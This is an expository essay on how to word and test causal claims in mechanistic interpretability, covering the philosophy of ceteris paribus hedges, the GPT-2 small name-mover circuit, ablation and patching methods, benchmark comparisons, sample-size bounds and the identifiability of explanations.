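A researcher wants to make a definite claim about a mechanism without knowing everything that could stop it working, and none of these answers quite allows that. Michael Strevens argues in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (2012) that it is possible. He starts with the claim that printing money causes inflation, which may not hold if, for example, people hide the new notes in their mattresses. A mechanism can fail because something it needs is missing, because something interferes, or because something reverses its effect. An economist can intend the claim to apply only when no such failure occurs, even if they can't list all the ways the mechanism could fail.

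Consider a causal claim of the form "in conditions Z, Fs are G". It can't mean that Z and F are all that some mechanism needs in order to produce G, since researchers rarely list every requirement. Nor can it mean that some mechanism or other has Z and F among its requirements, because one could build a contraption linking almost anything to anything. Strevens concludes that the claim is about one particular mechanism M, its target mechanism, and gives it these truth conditions, slightly reworded here:

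- Without a hedge: Z and F together produce G by way of M.
- With "ceteris paribus": if O holds, Z and F together produce G by way of M.

O is the smallest set of conditions guaranteeing that M has what it needs, that nothing interferes with it, and that nothing undoes its effect. Strevens assumes that M is deterministic.

The people making the claim usually can't say everything that O includes. Strevens calls such conditions of application "opaque". How M works determines what the conditions are, just as the nature of gold determined what counted as gold before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. So researchers may not know whether their own claim applies to the case they are studying.

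Strevens argues that scientists already treat their claims as carrying conditions that nobody can yet state. Suppose biologists testing "ravens are black" find a population of grey ravens that seem otherwise ordinary, and conclude that the claim is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked a step in the birds' metabolism. They would then decide that the grey ravens had never been relevant, because the claim concerned ravens' natural colouring mechanism. The claim had always carried a condition about the pollutant, although nobody could have stated it at the time.

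His second example comes from astronomy. Cepheids are stars whose brightness rises and falls in a regular cycle, and those with longer periods are brighter:

absolute magnitude = −2.81 log(period) − 1.43

Lower magnitudes mean brighter stars. Astronomers used a relation of this kind for years without knowing why Cepheids vary. If they had found a star that looked like a Cepheid but didn't fit the formula, and later learned that a different mechanism made it vary, they would have called it a new type of star, not a counterexample. Strevens notes that something close to this happened several times, such as when astronomers separated type II Cepheids from classical ones.

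A hedge of this kind doesn't make a claim trivial. If biologists had found that ravens are naturally grey and that the first black ones they saw had a rare disease, "ravens are black" would have been false even with the hedge.

The Phillips curve is a harder case. Many post-war economists believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, and governments may have tolerated inflation partly for that reason. In the 1970s both rose. A mechanism does behave as the curve describes, but only while people's expectations of inflation stay constant, which is unlikely if a government is manipulating the inflation rate. Strevens says the hedge does not restrict the claim to periods of constant expectations, and so does not make it true, because economists meant the claim to describe the mechanisms actually driving Western economies after the war, and those allowed expectations to change.

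The verdicts on the odd star and on the Phillips curve therefore depend on what people meant to talk about. Strevens leaves open whether a claim's original context determines its target or the present context can. If the present context can, researchers could save nearly any claim from an exception by deciding afterwards what the claim had been about. They can guard against this by writing down the intended cases before they test the claim.

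If the claim is about the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small favour one name over the other, the failures with "the keys" may or may not be counterexamples. If "the keys to" merely makes "the house" a more likely continuation than either name, a separate process caused the failures, and these sentences are like the grey ravens. If the mechanism ran undisturbed and still gave "John" the higher logit, they are real counterexamples. Comparing the two names' logits on these sentences would be a first step towards telling these cases apart.

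### Picking out a mechanism nobody understands

Henrietta Leavitt discovered a relation between brightness and period in a group of stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud. She didn't know why the stars varied, but she could still make a claim about whatever made them vary, and about any other star that varied for the same reason. Strevens argues that this works only if the group of examples is well defined, a single mechanism is responsible for all or nearly all of them, and there is a fact, independent of the researchers, about which other cases share that mechanism.

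If two mechanisms are at work, the claim has no definite target. Suppose researchers studied a mixed group of patients and concluded that diabetes causes high blood sugar. They would have combined type 1, in which the body can't make insulin, with type 2, in which cells don't respond to it properly. The hedge would be unclear, since the two mechanisms need different conditions, but the claim could still guide research. "Hysteria causes insomnia" is worse because it had no target mechanism at all. Victorian doctors had grouped together patients whose symptoms had many unrelated causes. Strevens considers such claims defective rather than false.

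Researchers can easily supply a group of examples for a language model, such as Wang and colleagues' sentences, but they can't assume that one mechanism produces the model's responses to all of them. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut operating together, so "the mechanism that produces 'Austin'" is ambiguous even for a single input.

### Whether two mechanisms are the same

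Strevens counts two events as having the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation. The explanation must leave out details that make no difference to what it explains. No two Cepheids are exactly alike in size or composition, but he expects one explanation of why they all fit Leavitt's relation. He thinks several existing theories of explanation, including his own and Woodward's, could supply the right level of detail.

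For networks, the criterion gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen what to explain and in how much detail. For example, no single explanation in terms of features covers all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts. A less detailed explanation might cover them all, such as that the model recognises that a preposition of time should come next. But if the explanation leaves out enough detail, any two ways of getting the right answer will count as the same.

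This problem is worse when we compare two trained models. Networks trained from different random starting points have different weights, so there is no reason to expect head 9 in one to do the same job as head 9 in the other. If two models had to use the same components to share a mechanism, hardly any would. If they only had to follow the same input-output rule, such as favouring the name that occurs once, models that compute the rule in quite different ways would count as sharing a mechanism. The useful standard lies somewhere between, perhaps requiring the same sequence of steps regardless of which heads carry them out. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium doesn't settle whether that model does the Mary and John task the same way GPT-2 small does.

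The most practical course is to define sameness by a list of tests. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, one can claim that two models respond alike to a stated set of interventions, and leave open whether another intervention would reveal a difference. This claim is weaker than saying the models share a mechanism, and different internal explanations may fit the same results, but it is clear what would refute it.

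### How interpretability papers word their claims

Two audits suggest that researchers rarely spell out their causal claims this carefully. For each of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues recorded which level of Pearl's hierarchy the method could support and which level the wording implied. They placed "is decodable from" at the level of association, "mediates" at intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" at counterfactuals. They left one purely conceptual claim unscored. In 99 of the other 185 (53.5%), the wording implied a higher level than the method could support. The gap was one level in 76 claims and two in 23. The most common mismatch was describing an activation patching experiment in language suggesting that it had found the only mechanism. Overclaiming was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

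The coders were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements with some human oversight, then seven models, including Opus 4.5, classified every claim using the same instructions. Their agreement on the level implied by the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which fell short of the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. All seven models agreed on only 34% of the claims, and the share they judged overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 53.5% in the main set to 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Fact-checking against the original papers covered 43 claims.

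The coding rules also raised the figure. "May encode" counted as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even where it might have meant only the circuit the paper had just described. When the team excused the gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. The coding instructions treat "encodes" as counterfactual, but the checklist the team offers other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If the auditors use the word in both senses, a gap that depends on it is weak evidence of overstatement. The audit does show that readers can't tell from the usual vocabulary how strong a claim is meant to be. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

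Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers stated the assumptions under which their evidence would single out their causal claim from the alternatives. None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. Five used a measure of success, such as how much the output changed after an ablation, as support for a causal claim without explaining why the result pointed to the proposed mechanism. In a second audit, two people checked 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

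The result for the 30 papers is much less informative than it sounds. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and research area, and an abstract doesn't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The audit of ten did search the main texts, but it used a single coder and a deliberately chosen set of papers. In the larger audit, agreement on how far papers disclosed their assumptions was 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale to alpha. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a measure of success in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. A paper can also state its assumptions without giving them a separate section.

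Their proposed remedy is still sensible. For the Mary and John circuit, Wang and colleagues would have to state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and that the difference between the names' logits captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways, which is unfair because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads. But those heads show why the assumption about parallel pathways needs stating, and "the keys" shows what a comparison of two names can miss.

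### A claim about Mary and John, rewritten

A loose summary of Wang and colleagues' experiment with repeated names might be "GPT-2 small picks the name that occurs only once". It suggests an exceptionless rule, gives no size for the effect, and doesn't specify which sentences it covers. Their results support something closer to this:

In GPT-2 small, mentioning the recipient a second time reduces the recipient's average logit lead over the giver from 3.56 to 1.23 and raises the share of sentences in which the giver's name scores higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. The second mention is a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", inserted between the two halves of the original. The recipient's name usually still scores higher after the insertion. The claim covers English sentences about two people, like the Mary and John example, built from Wang and colleagues' templates and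 first names. It excludes sentences about "the keys" until someone has compared the names' logits in them. The claim is refuted if, in a large new sample of the sentences it covers, the average lead falls by less than half the reported amount, or if inserting a sentence about the giver lowers the lead just as much.

This is a comparative claim, so it doesn't depend on a full list of what might interfere. It is also about an average, so the 76.6% of sentences in which the recipient's name still scores higher don't contradict it. The threshold of half is a judgement, but anyone repeating the experiment can see in advance what would count as failure.

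The rewritten claim also leaves out the reason for the effect. "Mary had a good day" gives Mary a second mention, but it also puts her name closer to the end of the prompt. The comparison sentence about John rules out extra length alone as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the position of Mary's name. Moving the sentence about Mary to the beginning would test this, because her name would occur twice but no closer to the end than in the original. Unless the lead also falls in that version, there isn't enough evidence to say "because it occurs only once".

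## How interventions test a causal claim

Moving the sentence about Mary would test a claim about the prompt. To test a claim about what happens between the prompt and the answer, researchers overwrite activations. Their methods differ in what they overwrite and what they replace it with, so a positive result means something different for each method.

### What a probe can establish

The main alternative to an intervention is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. For example, one could record the residual stream at "to" in thousands of Mary and John sentences and train a probe to predict which name occurs twice. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories say an activation represents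 a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences the model's behavior in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) used a probe to pick out certain heads in Mamba-2, a language model that passes a running state from token to token. Suppressing those heads' output made the model's predictions much worse, but a nearly separate set of heads had an effect at least as large, and disturbing the quantity the probe had read changed almost nothing. The probe had therefore found some of the heads that matter, but what it read from them didn't explain why they matter. In the older Mamba-1, the units the probe picked out did carry the effect, so one can't tell from the probe alone which situation applies.

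### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how much worse the model does. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the component was helping to produce that gap, at least with the rest of the network as it is. Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for the component's output.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. This is simple but arbitrary, because later layers may rely on the component's average output even if its variation carries no information. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the output from one other input. Both methods keep what is constant across the reference inputs and remove what varies.

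Wang and colleagues' reference sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Mean ablation over these sentences removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which task is being studied. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only those that choose between names.

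Removing components also damages a network in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

Across five models, circuits were clearly more important than random sets on five of six tasks. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with one method and 5.4 for circuits found with the other, so a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

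### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching uses two prompts that should have different answers. The clean prompt might be the original sentence, and the corrupted one might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers run both prompts and store the activations. They then run one prompt again, replacing chosen activations with those from the other, and measure the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

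When the activations come from the clean run and go into the corrupted run, the usual summary is the recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If Mary's lead is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference between the two unpatched runs. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the difference, and 1 means it restored all of it. A patched lead of 5 would give 1.5, because the patch would have pushed the model further towards "Mary" than the clean prompt did.

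Copying a component's clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying its corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. The results can differ. For example, if an output requires two units at once, noising either one reveals its effect, but denoising either one alone does not.

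Noising can also mislead when a model has backup components. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of heads in GPT-2 small this way, and the backup heads scored as more important than the heads they stand in for (0.74 against 0.14). When the team also held samples of downstream components at their original values, much as Halpern's definition suggests, the backup heads scored lower (0.60 against 1.16).

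Components can be sufficient in this sense even if they can't do the whole task themselves. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored only the three heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, and the average recovery was 0.964. Those heads come near the end of the computation, so their clean activations already contain the results of the earlier heads' work.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what chosen receivers get, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its value on the three-name version, only along direct routes to the receiver. These routes could pass through the residual stream and MLP blocks, but not through other attention heads. They then recomputed everything after the receiver. If Mary's lead falls, the head contributes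 to it by that route.

### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Together, the resulting 26 heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
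| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record at the second "John" to signal where the first one was |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Pass these signals to "to", where they steer the name movers away from "John" |
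| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" and raise her name's logit |
| Negative name movers (2) | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers (8) | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

The researchers tested each role separately. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is, rather than which name it is. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced Mary's lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

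Three further tests concerned the circuit as a whole, including faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the full model. When all heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated, Mary's average lead was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. If the circuit is missing a backup head, removing the head it backs up will impair the circuit more than the full model. Wang and colleagues found small gaps between the two when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the largest gaps, they found one with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire lead. They could not interpret most of these sets and said that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

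The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, after removing that set, removing the head as well changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It left out the backup and negative heads, yet its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, easily showed that it was incomplete.

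### The same circuit under other ablations

The 87% figure depends heavily on the method used to compute it. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with several reasonable variations of that method. Scores rose substantially when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and fell again when the ablation no longer distinguished positions in the sentence. Some variants gave scores below 0%. The variant that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

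The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average lead by the full model's average lead. If the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scoring each sentence first also gave substantially higher results. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Some outliers are to be expected when the full model's lead, which is the denominator, is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

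Which connections belong to a circuit can depend on the type of ablation, even when the model's workings are known. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Neither result is a mistake. Three circuit-finding algorithms had looked imperfect when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but could recover the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

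The seven studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of methodological choices. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for running such tests, warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

### Testing what a component computes

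A circuit specifies which components matter. A hypothesis about what those components *compute* also predicts that some changes to an activation will make no difference.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests these predictions. The researcher states what information each part of the network contributes, then replaces that part's activations with ones from other inputs that match the original on that information. If the duplicate token heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, replacing their output with their output on any other sentence with a repeated name in the same position should not hurt performance. The hypothesis is supported if the network still performs well after such replacements are made throughout. The rigorous form of the test treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues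 note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

An interchange intervention tests whether changing an activation has the specific effect the hypothesis predicts. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds two of them, stores their sum, S, at a particular internal location, and then adds the third.

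1. Run the hypothesised procedure on 1, 3 and 5. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Rerun the first sum with S set to 9. The output should be 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network, by copying the activation at the proposed location from the second run into the first.

If the network outputs 14, that is evidence that the location plays the role of S. If the network and the procedure agree in this way on every input, the procedure's variable is a causal abstraction of that part of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the two agree. A network can add perfectly and still score poorly, because it may compute its answers in a different way.

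A variable rarely has an activation to itself, so swapping a whole activation may change several things at once. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a small set of directions within the activation and swaps only those. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write such a swap as

h<sub>new</sub> = πh<sub>source</sub> + (I − π)h<sub>base</sub>

Here π keeps only the part of an activation along the chosen directions, and I − π keeps the rest. DAS trains the directions to make swaps produce the predicted outputs, so the result needs checking on pairs of inputs not used in training. *PLOT* (2026) points out that DAS also searches only the locations someone specifies, such as a particular layer.

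Muratore and Mathis observe that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the procedure's output after a swap. Two procedures that predict the same outputs for all the tested swaps therefore score equally. A high score supports the claim that these directions carry a variable with the predicted effects, but not every detail of the procedure used to generate the predictions.

### Steering

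In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations and measure how its behaviour changes. They often find the direction by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Unlike an interchange intervention, steering doesn't take the new value from a second prompt, so it can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces.

If a model becomes ruder as researchers add more of a direction to its activations, they have found a way to control rudeness on the prompts they tried, but they have not shown that the model uses this direction when it is rude without the intervention. Muratore and Mathis cite earlier findings that the best directions for detecting a concept differ from the best directions for changing it, and that the effects of steering can vary greatly between prompts.

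Their own method tries to achieve both. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which of them a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher would list the four option labels and state that the model should choose the option in the same position as the other prompt's answer. The training targets come from the model's own probabilities for the listed answers, so nobody has to label the correct ones. After training for both purposes, the method produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases, more than swaps from real prompts achieved at the same location. This control is useful, but an intervention that outperforms the model's natural activations is weak evidence about what those activations normally do.

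### Gradient approximations

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component on each prompt, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if an activation changed very slightly:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

This is accurate if the output changes along a straight line between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong if the output follows a curve. With the output σ(6A + 6B − 3) from the earlier example and both units on, switching A off lowers the output by 0.047. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.0007, because the curve is almost flat there.

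Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two states. In the example, averaging over the midpoints of five equal steps gives 0.045. EAP-IG, a widely used method, applies this idea to the connections between components. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total contribution as it passes back through the layers.

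A high estimated effect is a reason to run the real intervention, because the approximation can be wrong and different approximations disagree. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In this comparison, the choice of method changed a circuit's components more than the choice of task did.

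### Comparing the methods on MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark because researchers needed a common test for their many methods. It uses fixed prompts and fixed pairs for patching on four tasks: Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating variables.

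The circuit part scores each method at many circuit sizes. Faithfulness has the same form as the recovery score, with 0 for a model whose components are all ablated and 1 for the full model. CPR is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The further a circuit scores above 1, the better its CPR and the worse its CMD.

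Among the methods in the original comparison, a version of EAP-IG did best overall. Its CMD on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Surprisingly, exact patching did not always score best. On the same task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the computation exact patching requires limited them to fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

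*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open competition improved the scores but had no single overall winner. Combining several methods generally gave the best CPR, and discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP achieved the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

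The newest circuit results come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues in October 2026. Their method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of components instead of single ones. On MIB's public test data, one untuned run beat the released circuits of MAttr, another 2026 method, on CMD and on two new measures. The first measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, and the second measures how far that drop exceeds the drop on other tasks. They did not claim a win on CPR. MAttr's circuits considerably overshoot the full model's performance on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, which raises their CPR score. So the best method still depends on whether the goal is to find components that help the model answer correctly or to copy its behaviour faithfully.

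DAS was the best of the original methods for locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activations' own coordinates. DAS's success depended on the variable. On Llama 3.1, at the best layer, swaps had the predicted effect 91% of the time for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, but only 65% for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The model may not add by carrying, or DAS may have failed to find the variable.

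In the 2025 competition, two extensions of DAS with non-linear steps did better. For the variable "which continent is this city on?", the average over layers rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Two 2026 methods need less supervision. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) groups activations into local regions. Its method beat the other unsupervised methods and often came close to supervised ones. In November, Muratore and Mathis matched supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training, but without hand-prepared pairs of prompts.

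### From a score to a definite claim

A recovery of 0.97 on some prompts is a fact about those prompts. To generalise from it, a researcher has to say which quantity the 0.97 estimates. Asiaee defines this estimand as an average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

X is an input, I is an intervention and Y is a score between 0 and 1. D is the procedure for choosing inputs, and Π is the procedure for choosing interventions. For GPT-2 small, the claim might be that restoring a particular set of 13 heads recovers, on average, at least 95% of the lead across Mary and John sentences drawn from stated templates and names. Each sentence's recovery is limited to between 0 and 1, which keeps a few extreme sentences from dominating the average but also hides any recovery above 100%.

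A causal claim should state which interventions it covers, as well as which inputs. Asiaee reduced one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to the 256 whose activations varied most. In each test, Asiaee ran the original and reduced networks on one image, replaced the values of a random selection of the 256 units in both with their values from a second image's run, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit.

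When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the reduced network and the original agreed 99.0% of the time. This changes about 26 units, so it tests whether the reduced network follows the original under mild disturbance. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. This changes about 128 units and produces a state that is half one image and half another, so it tests agreement under drastic recombination. Both results are correct, but "the reduced network is 99% faithful" is misleading without the swap rate. The rate should suit the purpose. For example, someone planning to make only small changes to the network needs the claim about mild disturbance.

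### How many runs, and when to stop

For scores between 0 and 1, a bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error, δ is the accepted chance that the true average lies outside it, and the logarithm is natural. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is about 3.689. A margin of 0.05 requires 3.689 / 0.005, which rounds up to 738 runs. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445, because a margin one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many runs. The bound holds if the runs are independent draws from D and Π and the researcher fixes n in advance.

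Researchers often break the last assumption by checking the result every hundred runs and stopping once it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned sample size. Each extra look adds another chance to miss, and stopping at the first favourable result selects for those misses. Ten separate experiments with a 5% error rate would produce at least one error about 40% of the time. Successive looks at the same experiment share most of their data, so the risk still grows with each look, but more slowly.

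A confidence sequence fixes this by giving an interval for every sample size, with at most a δ chance that *any* of them misses the true value. The simplest version divides δ among the intervals, allowing the one after n runs an error probability of δ<sub>n</sub> = 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ. The researcher can then stop at any time for any reason, but the intervals are wider. After 738 runs, the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05.

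A more efficient version tests each possible value of the average with a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new score at odds that would be fair if the proposed value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can reject the value if the money reaches 20. Scores often vary little, and the bets make use of this while the simpler bound does not. For the 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, Asiaee needed 102 runs this way to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 using the simpler bound.

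These methods measure an average precisely, but as Asiaee stresses, they can't establish that the average captures the mechanism of interest. They also cover only one claim, chosen in advance. Someone who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one has 144 chances to be misled. Dividing δ by 144 corrects for this, but a margin of 0.05 then requires 1,732 runs per head instead of 738.

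## When random networks and rival mechanisms pass the same tests

Repeating a test makes the score more precise, but it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that would both get that score. Such ties are common in interpretability. Researchers have found thousands of conflicting explanations for one tiny network, and convincing structure in networks that had learned nothing.

### What it takes to single out one explanation

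Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its unknown parameters, θ, always give different probability distributions, P<sub>θ</sub>, for the data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P<sub>θ</sub> ≠ P<sub>θ′</sub>

Someone who observes only the sum of two numbers, for example, can't work out either number, however many sums they see.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the idea to explanations of networks. A researcher has to choose a distribution μ of causal questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is then an average over questions q drawn from μ:

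L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. Two rival hypotheses are that the output copies A and that it copies B.

| Test | Output if it copies A | Output if it copies B |
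|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, both units set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, both units set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, only A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who runs only the first four tests can show that the layer causes the output, but not which unit does, because both hypotheses have zero error on those tests. The last test separates them, which makes the task identifiable only if they are the only candidates. A third hypothesis, that the output is 1 only when both units are 1, agrees with "copies A" on all five tests. Identifiability therefore depends on both the tests and the candidates.

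Many causal quantities in interpretability are identifiable. For example, the effect of patching a particular head on particular prompts has a definite value, because the researcher has the network and chooses the intervention. But as Méloux and colleagues point out, a large effect doesn't show that the mechanism is in that head, since other heads may be able to perform the same function.

Looking at the wiring would settle the question in the example. Researchers have all of GPT-2 small's wiring too, but they want a simpler description of it, and several may fit equally well.

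### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted such descriptions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every part of it.

They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each of these, the team looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

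They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that might carry it out. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for places where interchange interventions always had the predicted effect. The search found 159 minimal matches, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and use the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible.

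Some of these conflicts are less serious than the total suggests. The team lists 24 labellings of one circuit from another XOR network, and two of them differ only in how they label a single unit. That unit receives one signal for "not both inputs are on" and another for "neither input is on". One labelling treats it as an OR gate, while the other treats it as passing on the "not both" signal. The two labels would give different results only if "neither" were on while "not both" was off, which no input can produce.

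Another conflict arises because the labels only allow yes or no. In half of the 24 labellings, one first-layer unit means "not both", and in the other half it means "neither". The unit's activation distinguishes three cases (neither input on, one on, both on), so each label has to merge two of them. Allowing three-valued variables would remove this disagreement.

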